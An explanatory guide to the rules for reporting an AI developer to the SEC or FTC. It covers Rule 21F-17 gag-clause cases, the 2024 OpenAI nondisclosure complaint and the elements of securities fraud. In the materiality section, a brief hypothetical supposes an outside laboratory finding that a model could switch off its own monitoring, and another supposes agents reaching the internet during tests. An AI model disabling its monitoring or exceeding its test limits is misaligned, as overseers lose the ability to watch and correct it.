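# Reporting an AI company to the SEC or the FTC: whistleblower rules, awards and their reach over misuse of models by company leaders

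## What the SEC and the FTC police, and which AI companies they cover

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are United States government agencies that police companies. The SEC enforces the laws on selling and trading shares, bonds and other securities. The FTC enforces federal consumer-protection law and, with the Department of Justice, antitrust law. Both accept tips from people who work inside companies. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about confidentiality terms in employee agreements at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

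Congress wrote the main statutes behind both agencies decades before anyone sold an AI model. An employee with evidence of wrongdoing at an AI company therefore has to show how it wronged investors, if the tip goes to the SEC, or consumers, if it goes to the FTC. Some wrongdoing fits easily, such as the ordinary fraud of a founder who raises money by lying about what the software can do. It is much less clear what either agency could do about a chief executive who secretly uses a model for their own purposes, if the model works as advertised.

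### The SEC

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929 wrecked public confidence in the markets. The SEC sums up the laws of that period in two ideas. Companies that offer securities to the public must tell the truth about their business, the securities and the risks, and those who sell and trade securities must treat investors fairly and honestly. Because these laws protect investors, the SEC has grounds to act when an AI company harms a member of the public only if the same conduct also wronged investors.

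SEC staff investigate in private. They can interview witnesses informally and review trading data, and once they have a formal order they can subpoena testimony and documents. They take their findings to the commissioners, who decide whether to bring a case. According to the SEC's *How Investigations Work* (2013), the agency can ask a federal court for an injunction (an order to stop breaking the law), civil penalties and disgorgement (the return of illegal profits). An injunction can also require audits or special supervision of the company, and anyone who breaks it risks further fines or prison for contempt. The court may also bar a person from serving as an officer or director. Many cases settle before trial.

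In *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided unanimously on 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the SEC can obtain disgorgement of a wrongdoer's profits without proving that investors lost money. The SEC must still prove a violation. The federal appeals courts had split on whether investor loss was required, according to *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026). The ruling matters for misconduct by executives at fast-growing companies, where a leader can profit from a fraud while the company's shares keep rising in value.

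The SEC cannot send anyone to prison for fraud, but federal prosecutors sometimes bring a criminal case over the same facts. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising-technology company, faced both an SEC case and a criminal case after he fabricated results for the company's AI product. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of AI cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

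Anyone filing a tip should expect the SEC to be slow and selective. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026), partners at the law firm Sidley Austin, report that it brought 456 enforcement actions in the fiscal year ending September 2025, the fewest in at least 20 years. The SEC's explanation, in *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), is that the current commissioners have turned back to fraud, and that fraud cases can take two years or more to show results. The agency has an interest in presenting a low number favourably, but its stated priority still favours a tip about lies to investors over one about poor record-keeping. Since February 2025 it has also had a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, which expressly covers fraud involving AI.

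### The FTC

The FTC's central power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (2025) describes a separate test for each. A practice is deceptive if it involves a significant statement, omission or act that is likely to mislead a consumer behaving reasonably. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. So the FTC can act on some harmful conduct even if nobody lied, provided the people harmed are consumers.

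In consumer cases, the FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which can require the recipient to produce documents, testify or answer questions in writing. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order a company to report on its organisation, conduct, practices and management, including for a general study when it suspects no violation. On that wording, the FTC could order every large AI developer to report who can run its unreleased models and who reviews the logs.

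If the commissioners have reason to believe that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. To settle, the company signs a consent agreement, usually without admitting liability, and the FTC publishes the proposed order for 30 days of public comment before deciding whether to make it final. If the company contests the complaint, an administrative law judge hears the case, and appeals go to the full Commission and then to a federal appeals court. The FTC can also go directly to a federal court for an injunction.

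A company that breaches Section 5 for the first time ordinarily pays no civil penalty for the breach itself. The FTC can seek civil penalties when a company violates a final order, knowingly breaks an FTC trade rule, or engages in a practice it knows the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. To win compensation for consumers after an administrative order, the FTC must go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The order is therefore the FTC's main tool, because it binds the company's future conduct and each later violation carries its own penalty.

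The FTC has authority over companies that operate for profit, with exceptions such as banks and common carriers. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, a for-profit form with a stated public purpose, so the for-profit requirement does not exempt them. A purely charitable research laboratory might fall outside the FTC's authority.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the SEC and the FTC in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). Both agencies offer whistleblowers confidentiality, but only the SEC pays awards and investigates retaliation.

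### Private companies and reporting companies

The FTC's powers are the same whether or not a company's shares trade on an exchange, but the distinction matters a great deal for the SEC. A reporting company must file regular public reports with the SEC. A private company, as used here, has no publicly traded shares and files no such reports.

A company usually becomes a reporting company by selling shares to the public under a registration statement, the disclosure document that contains the prospectus, or by listing shares on a US exchange. A private company can also become one as it grows. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a company must register once it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares held by 2,000 people, or by 500 people who are not accredited investors (roughly, investors whose wealth or expertise lets them buy shares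 outside a public offering). The company can leave out of this count people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan, so an AI developer can give equity to thousands of staff and remain private.

A reporting company files an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the financial and certain other information in these reports. The company also files a Form 8-K after specified events, such as a change of control or a director's departure, often within four business days. All of these filings appear on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, as soon as the company submits them.

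Private companies do not have to file the reports, but the ban on fraud still applies to them. The standard example is Theranos, a private blood-testing company that raised more than $700 million while, according to the SEC, exaggerating what its analyser could do. The SEC's announcement of the case, *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), states that being non-public or at an early stage does not exempt a company from the anti-fraud rules. Without admitting or denying the allegations, the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty, return 18.9 million shares, give up voting control of Theranos and be barred for ten years from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

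The SEC has since applied the same rules to a private AI company. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping-app startup Nate, alleging that he had raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers were entering many of the orders by hand. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) lists the relief the agency wants, including an officer-and-director bar and disgorgement. Prosecutors have also indicted him, and he has pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described the matter as the first AI-disclosure case heading toward trial instead of settlement, so no court had yet tested the theory at trial.

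Private companies do escape scrutiny. Winship's *Private Company Fraud* argues that the shift away from public listing has deprived the authorities of information they need to detect and punish fraud. Without quarterly filings that outsiders can compare against events, the SEC depends more heavily on people with inside knowledge.

### Which AI developers have listed

Most of the large American developers are now reporting companies or belong to one. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have been listed for many years. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, followed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*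 that the company set aside up to a fifth of the shares on offer for retail investors. Its shareholders therefore include ordinary savers as well as funds.

OpenAI is the large exception. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that the company announced on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic's filing, that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO). A confidential filing is a draft that SEC staff review before the public can read it, and it does not make the company a reporting company. In August the finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, and in September the company ruled out 2026. By 1 December it expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

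OpenAI is selling securities in the meantime. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a round in which investors reportedly wired $11 billion on 6 November, and EconoTimes reports that the company is seeking up to $20 billion in all. The ban on fraud already covers what OpenAI's executives tell those investors, even though the public cannot read it. Consumer law also applies before the listing. Within days of the June filing, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company, and New York had served a subpoena for records on advertising, user data, minors and internal policies (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

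Listing changes an employee's position mainly because it makes the company's claims to investors public. At a private company, the statements that matter most under securities law are in pitch decks and funding documents that few staff see, so an engineer may know what an executive did but not what investors were told about it. At a reporting company, the engineer can check the prospectus or latest annual report against what they know. Staff at xAI or Google DeepMind would look in the parent company's filings. Federal protection against retaliation is also broader at reporting companies. But an employee who holds shares and knows of serious undisclosed misconduct could commit insider trading by selling before the news comes out.

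### Misuse by leaders: one example in three versions

Leadership misuse here means that the people who run a company use its AI models for their own ends, in ways the company has not authorised or disclosed. Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer secretly directs an unreleased model, more capable than anything on the market, to work for a private political cause. An employee finds the records and is sure of what they mean.

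In version A, the company has never made any statement about who may use its unreleased models or for what, so the employee cannot point to one that the executive's conduct has made false.

In version B, the company has stated in its prospectus or in a published safety policy that it prevents such use. The employee can now compare a specific claim with the records. Investors may have relied on that claim, and customers may have too if it appeared in a policy addressed to the public, so both agencies have a possible interest.

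In version C, the executive also takes a private financial benefit, including the company's computing power. Computing power is among the most expensive things an AI developer buys. Deutscher cites a report that OpenAI alone has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres. An executive who diverts a meaningful amount of computing power for personal ends takes something of value from the company, whatever the model does with it.

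The political work and the danger to people outside the company are the same in all three versions, but the law may treat them very differently. Version B is closest to the AI cases the SEC has brought so far. In each case that Quinn Emanuel surveyed, a company or its founder had overstated what the technology could do or hidden how it worked. None of those cases concerned an executive's use of a working model.

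## What an employee's contract can forbid: the 2024 OpenAI complaint and the SEC's rule on gag clauses

Employees of AI developers commonly sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) when they join, and often another when they leave. "NDA" here also covers non-disparagement clauses, which are promises not to criticise the company. With a narrow exception for lawyers, these agreements cannot lawfully stop an employee who has evidence against an executive from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. An SEC rule in force since 2011 forbids anyone to obstruct such a report. In 2024 whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule.

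### The exit agreements and the open letter

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms that OpenAI set for departing staff. Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted the central passage on his blog the same day. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox estimated that this stake was likely worth millions of dollars.

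OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called the provision a mistake that he had not known about. Vox then obtained more documents. According to Gizmodo, some of the equity clawback provisions reportedly bore the signatures of Altman and of Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and some employees had only a week to choose between signing and forfeiting their equity. The signatures weakened the claim that senior management knew nothing, although an executive can sign a document without reading every clause. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

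The threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. A former employee deciding whether to speak had to consider the risk of losing a large sum of money, with no way of knowing whether the company would continue to hold back.

On 4 June current and former OpenAI employees and others in the industry published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to exempt staff from NDAs so that they could warn regulators and the public about the technology's risks. William Saunders, a signatory who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, told Business Insider that the NDAs were one reason for the letter's four principles. The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it covers illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

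The publicity changed practice at more than one company. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reports that Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements. Anthropic said that it would not enforce existing terms against employees who raised safety concerns.

### The complaint and the letter of 1 July

In the same month as the open letter, the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto filed a formal complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. The firm acted for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 July it sent a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair. The press obtained the letter through the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican and longtime advocate for whistleblowers, and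 the first report appeared on 13 July.

Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists the four faults that the lawyers found in the agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
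- The agreements were themselves confidential, although in the lawyers' view their terms violated securities law.
- Employees had to give up money that Congress intended for whistleblowers, which includes SEC awards.

The consent requirement would have been especially damaging to anyone reporting an executive, because the employee would have had to tell the company about the report, and so lose anonymity, before going to the SEC. Secrecy about the agreement itself was also a problem, because people who believe they may not show a contract to anyone are unlikely to learn that part of it is unlawful.

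For each of these objections, the lawyers cited companies that the SEC had already penalised. On the waiver of awards, they listed orders against BlueLinx and Health Net in 2016, BlackRock and HomeStreet in 2017 and the streaming company Gaia in 2023. They could therefore argue that the SEC only had to apply its existing position to an AI company.

Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, also alleged in The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade-secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already gives immunity from trade-secret liability to a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Unlike the SEC's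 rule, this immunity extends beyond securities law, but it does not cover giving the secret to a newspaper.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained a nondisclosure clause, and tell past and present employees that they could report violations confidentially. They also asked the SEC to fine the company for each improper agreement, even if it had already corrected the terms. The lawyers referred to OpenAI's "prior NDAs" and asked the SEC to review the company's apparent efforts to comply with the agency's rules, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*.

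OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, meaning reports that the law forbids employers to punish. She added that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This answered the first of the four objections, but she did not directly address the consent requirement or the waiver of awards.

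### Questions from Congress and OpenAI's replies

Five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat, wrote to Altman on 22 July about safety and employee agreements. OpenAI replied on 31 July. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), the company promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except mutual ones. In a mutual agreement, which can come out of a negotiated departure, the company also promises not to criticise the employee.

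The next day, Grassley (2024) sent his own questions. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive language from all its agreements and requested copies of the new versions. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Finally, he asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. The question about permission was the most probing, because the answer would show whether the consent clause had filtered disclosures in practice.

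Grassley's staff had already asked for the agreements but had not received them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI told the press that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May and since updated its documents. It also said its policy protected employees who raised issues with any national, federal, state or local agency.

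A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, questioned that defence. OpenAI had told the five senators that its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency. Warren and Trahan (2024) asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's severance or nondisclosure agreement. A company can usually rewrite its handbook on its own, but an exit agreement is a contract the employee signed, sometimes with a great deal of money at stake.

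OpenAI later published its policy on reporting and released an expanded version on 12 January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers reports to outside authorities such as the SEC and Congress, and does not require employees to notify the company first. That reverses the consent requirement described in the 2024 complaint. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy among the leading AI companies. AIWI had reviewed the previous version and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership, so it was partly judging OpenAI's response to AIWI's own advice.

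### What is known about the SEC's response

No SEC enforcement action against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether an investigation had begun. An SEC representative told Business Insider that the agency does not comment on "the existence or nonexistence of a possible whistleblower submission" (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024).

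This silence proves little, because the SEC investigates in private and may close a matter without announcing anything. The time between a faulty contract and a published order also varies widely. Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, settled in September 2023, about five months after the SEC first contacted it. The shoe retailer Foot Locker stopped using its last unlawful agreements in June 2024, and the SEC's order came almost two years later. An OpenAI case would already have taken longer than either, which makes an order against the company somewhat less likely. But the SEC generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so it could still act until spring 2029 on an agreement from spring 2024.

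### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

The complaint is based on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted to carry out the whistleblower provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The official text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. It gives the example of enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement.

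"Any action" covers much more than suing a whistleblower. The SEC has applied the phrase to severance agreements, a compliance manual and settlements between financial firms and their clients. It has also objected to a release in which departing employees stated that they had not filed a complaint with any federal agency. Mondaq's *Has the SEC Put the Proverbial Horse Before the Cart?* questions whether asking for such a statement impedes anyone. The statement does not forbid a future report, but an employee who has already gone to the SEC must lie, reveal the report or give up the severance pay.

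The SEC can find a violation without identifying anyone who stayed silent. *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) states that the SEC knew of no employee who had declined to report because of the agreement, and of no attempt by Foot Locker to enforce it. The SEC still found a violation because the wording discouraged reports. It had taken the same approach in 2021 to a compliance manual at the brokerage firm Guggenheim Securities, as the law firm Proskauer noted. This makes the rule much easier to enforce, because people silenced by a contract are hard to find, and the SEC can prove a violation largely from the document.

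Rule 21F-17(a) says "no person" and makes no exception for private companies. When the SEC penalised Monolith, it warned that its rules on this point bind private and public companies alike (SEC, 2023), so being private gives OpenAI no defence. Some lawyers consider the wording excessive, and Bishop calls the rule "outrageously broad" in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* KBR, Monolith, J.P. Morgan Securities and Foot Locker all settled, so no judge reviewed the SEC's reading in those cases.

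The exception for lawyers covers information about the legal representation of a client, so a company lawyer who learned of an executive's conduct while advising the company cannot assume that the rule overrides professional confidentiality. The second half of the rule lets SEC staff talk directly to other employees who have contacted the agency, without asking the company's lawyers for consent.

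### The gag and the dangers behind it

The rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law, not conversations with journalists, outside safety researchers or rival companies. It also does not make a dangerous AI system a securities violation. OpenAI could have satisfied the rule by rewriting its agreements to exempt every report to the SEC, and still have enforced confidentiality against an employee who told the public that a model was unsafe.

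The 2024 complaint therefore mainly challenged the gag clauses. Staff wanted to warn people about the technology, but the violations documented in the letter to Gensler were all contract terms. The lawyers presented the dangers of AI as a reason for urgency and cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called on agencies to use existing law against AI-related harms. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the argument under Rule 21F-17 did not depend on it.

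Kohn (2024) said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that the complaint also sought an investigation into "the underlying issues or misconduct that employees may have been intimidated from disclosing". His statement did not specify any such misconduct. To bring a case over it, the SEC would have needed a link to securities law, such as a false statement to investors about safety testing.

The same limit applies in the case of the chief executive who secretly uses an unreleased model for a political cause. In version B, if the company has told investors that it prevents such use, an employee can report a possible securities violation, and the contract cannot lawfully prevent this. The same is true in version C if the executive hid the private benefit from investors. In version A, the company has made no statement, so it is less clear that the report concerns securities law, and the employee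 may need another legal basis for breaking confidentiality. The FTC maintains that contracts that obstruct its investigations are unenforceable. Grassley has since introduced a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with explicit protections for people who develop and deploy AI.

### How the SEC has enforced the rule

The SEC brought the first case in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR's confidentiality statement required employees to get permission from company lawyers before discussing certain matters, much like the consent requirement alleged at OpenAI. KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. KBR also agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed the statement and tell them they did not need permission to approach a government agency.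 For current staff at an AI company, such a notice may matter more than the fine, because a clause can keep deterring people who never hear that the company has abandoned it.

Monolith's agreements seemed more carefully written. They preserved the right to take part in government investigations but barred people who signed from collecting money awarded by an agency. *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the language seemed standard and that the company had only 236 employees. Only 22 people had signed the agreement, according to the law firm Troutman (2023), yet Monolith paid a $225,000 penalty. It had already updated its terms and notified the people affected.

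The SEC imposed the largest penalty under the rule, $18 million, on J.P. Morgan Securities in January 2024. The firm's agreements with clients required them to keep secret the facts of disputes over their accounts and the existence of the agreements. OpenAI reportedly required the same kind of secrecy about its exit terms. In September 2024 the SEC announced seven more settlements and brought a separate case against a broker-dealer and two investment advisers over agreements with their clients.

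GAO found that the SEC had brought 32 actions over attempts to impede reporting between the start of its whistleblower programme in 2011 and November 2024. Eleven of them came in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the highest annual number on record. The OpenAI complaint reached the SEC during that fiscal year.

The SEC has since de-emphasised these cases, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). They were also rare during the first Trump administration, when the agency brought only one, by Proskauer's count. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight reported that the Foot Locker order of 22 May 2026 was the first under the current chair, Paul Atkins, and took it as a sign of continuity. Debevoise gave a more cautious assessment, cited in Ervine's *SEC Enforcement* (2026), that the SEC may bring fewer cases but its staff will still pursue wording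 they regard as clearly unlawful.

Foot Locker had required about 148 departing employees, including senior executives and staff in finance and legal roles, to waive SEC awards in exchange for severance pay. It started removing the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but missed some of its templates. The penalty was $148,000, which Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calculates as $1,000 per agreement. Monolith had paid roughly ten times as much per agreement. Two cases are too few to establish a standard penalty, but at Foot Locker's rate a thousand unlawful agreements would cost a company $1 million, which would hardly matter to a developer of OpenAI's size.

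The SEC pays whistleblower awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and KBR, Monolith and Foot Locker all paid far less. An employee whose only evidence is an unlawful clause is therefore unlikely to receive an award, though the contract may still be worth sending to the SEC along with evidence of a larger violation.

### How to read a clause

The Foot Locker agreement is a good example of unlawful wording because its opening reassurance makes it seem harmless. It stated that it "does not prevent you from filing a charge or participating in an investigation" and listed the SEC among the agencies employees could approach. But the next sentence removed the incentive to report: "you are waiving the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits".

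OpenAI's 2026 policy uses the permitted kind of wording. It tells staff that "you are always free to report concerns to an outside authority", and it requires no advance notice. A contract clause that closely followed the SEC's cases would also protect the right to an award. It might read: "Nothing in this agreement limits your right to communicate with the SEC or any other government agency, to give it information without telling the company, or to receive an award for doing so."

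Some exceptions are narrower than they look. A clause may allow an employee to answer a subpoena or an agency's questions but not cover contacting the agency first. Another may permit disclosures "required by law", which does not cover voluntary reports. Non-disparagement and confidentiality terms can also be in separate documents, and an exception in one may not apply to the other.

Lawful agreements can still restrict what employees disclose. When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) explained that it continues to prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. The policy applies to everyone who works at OpenAI, and it lists as misconduct both leaks to the media and the use of company information, resources, money or other property for personal purposes. An employee who saw an executive divert computing power for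 private ends could therefore cite the policy in an internal report or a tip to an agency.

Former employees may still hold an older agreement that contradicts the current policy. Specialists told GAO that courts are unlikely to enforce very broad NDAs, but that people who signed them often do not know this and may be deterred from finding out by the cost of a lawyer. Former employees can ask the company to confirm in writing that the old restrictions no longer apply, but the request may alert the company. Rule 21F-17 does not require them to ask, and those who want to remain anonymous can take the agreement to an independent lawyer instead.

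## Judging whether investors were misled

An employee who is free to talk to the SEC still needs to know whether the facts suggest a securities violation. The most likely violation is fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids deceiving people in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. Most cases under the rule depend on what a company or its executives told investors.

A tip does not have to prove the whole case, because SEC staff can subpoena evidence the employee cannot see. But they have much better reason to open an investigation if the tip touches on each part of the offence.

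### What the SEC has to prove

In a case over a statement, the SEC must prove four things:

- The defendant made a false statement of fact, or one that misled investors because of what it left out.
- The falsehood or omission was material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably weigh it in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote.
- The defendant acted with scienter, which means an intent to deceive. Federal appeals courts also accept recklessness, such as ignoring obvious signs that a claim was false.
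- The deception had a connection with a purchase or sale of securities.

Scienter is often the hardest element for outsiders to establish because it depends on what an executive knew at the time. Insiders are more likely to have the email or test report that shows what the executive knew.

The SEC has less to prove under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers obtaining money through a misleading statement in the sale of securities. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that negligence is enough. An executive who raised money by repeating a false claim about a safety test without checking it could be liable even if they believed it.

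Investors who sue on their own behalf under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that they bought or sold the security, relied on the misstatement and lost money because of it. A 1995 statute requires them to state specific facts in their complaint that strongly suggest scienter, usually before they can demand any of the company's documents.

iLearningEngines, which sold AI-driven business software, illustrates the difference. In March 2026 a federal court permanently dismissed its investors' class action. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm that defended the former chief executive, the investors had not adequately alleged a misstatement, scienter, a loss caused by the fraud or their own standing to sue. Three weeks later, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of the same executive and the former finance chief. They allege that the two men fabricated "virtually all" of the company's customer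 relationships and revenue (Carrier Management, 2026). The allegations are unproven, but the failure of a shareholder suit evidently does not mean that the authorities have no case.

### Materiality: how likely and how costly

Many warnings about AI concern accidents that will probably not happen. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) is the leading case on whether a possible event can be material. Basic had denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its expected magnitude, judged against the company's activity as a whole.

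Security staff at a hypothetical AI developer worth $1 trillion estimate a 2% chance that, within a year, one of its agents will cause an incident costing the company $150 billion in damages and lost business. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $3 billion. A $50 million fine that is 90% likely has an expected cost of $45 million, so the improbable incident is about 67 times as important by this measure.

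Investors' existing beliefs also matter. Suppose the company told them that its agents could not reach the internet during tests, so they put the chance at 0.2%. They would expect a loss of $300 million, and the false assurance would have hidden a further $2.7 billion of expected loss. The company's lawyers would reply that this is about 0.25% of its value, less than many shares move in a day. Neither side could point to a fixed threshold, because courts look at the circumstances as a whole. SEC staff have warned since 1999 against treating accounting errors below 5% as automatically unimportant.

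Evidence of danger can be material without being statistically significant. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued a cold remedy maker for not disclosing reports that users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, but the Supreme Court rejected that as the test of materiality. By the same reasoning, a few internal incident reports could be material if they concern the model that brings in most of a developer's revenue.

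But materiality depends on the danger to investors, and shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose a $1 trillion company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage to the public. The expected harm to everyone is $10 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $1 billion. An employee worried about the harm to the public will have to explain the smaller loss to shareholders when reporting to the SEC.

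### Silence, half-truths and vague assurances

A company can lawfully stay silent about a material fact it knows. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that Macquarie had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, although a subsidiary made money storing high-sulphur fuel. The Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with statements, even if another SEC rule required the disclosure. A half-truth, which is a statement made misleading by what it leaves out, does violate it. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert, which is a half-truth, whereas telling them nothing would be a pure omission.

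An AI developer tells investors a half-truth if it says that an outside laboratory tested its model before release but omits that the laboratory found the model could switch off its own monitoring. A developer that has never mentioned outside testing does not commit this kind of fraud by withholding a bad result.

Some silence can still violate securities law after *Macquarie*. The Court did not rule on schemes to defraud, which other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover. The SEC can also charge a reporting company directly for leaving required information out of its periodic reports. An executive who trades on undisclosed information can be liable for insider trading.

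A company can also mislead investors with accurate figures. RTI Surgical, a medical technology company, shipped customers' orders early to meet its quarterly revenue targets. In August 2026 a federal court ruled for the SEC, without a trial, on most of its claims against the former chief executive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). Undisputed evidence showed that he knew about the practice and its risks to future revenue, and neither had been adequately disclosed to investors.

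Vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously" fail for a different reason. No one could check them, and courts assume that reasonable investors give them little weight. Lawyers call such statements puffery, and judges often dismiss legal claims based on them at an early stage.

This can protect a company whose leader broke its ethics code. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found inaccurate expense reports that concealed his relationship with a contractor. Shareholders sued, arguing that the ethics code he had publicly promoted had misled them. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, upheld the dismissal of the suit. The judges regarded the code as aspirational, not as a factual claim that everyone at the company was complying with it.

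An employee reading a developer's safety policy should therefore look for sentences specific enough to be false, such as "No model goes into use until an outside laboratory has tested it." "We aim to test our models rigorously" is probably too vague. Many safety policies contain both kinds of sentence, and a word like "aim" or "generally" can make a sentence useless to the SEC.

### False statements in a prospectus

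The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus. They do not have to show that anyone meant to deceive them or, in most cases, that they read the document. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care.

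Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that the rules required the company to include. A developer that left such a fact out of its prospectus could therefore be liable to those buyers even if *Macquarie* ruled out a claim under Rule 10b-5.

Phrasing a claim as an opinion gives only partial protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a company's stated belief that its contracts were lawful. The Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" could mislead investors if nobody had tested the safeguards, or if the company's own security team had reported that they did not work.

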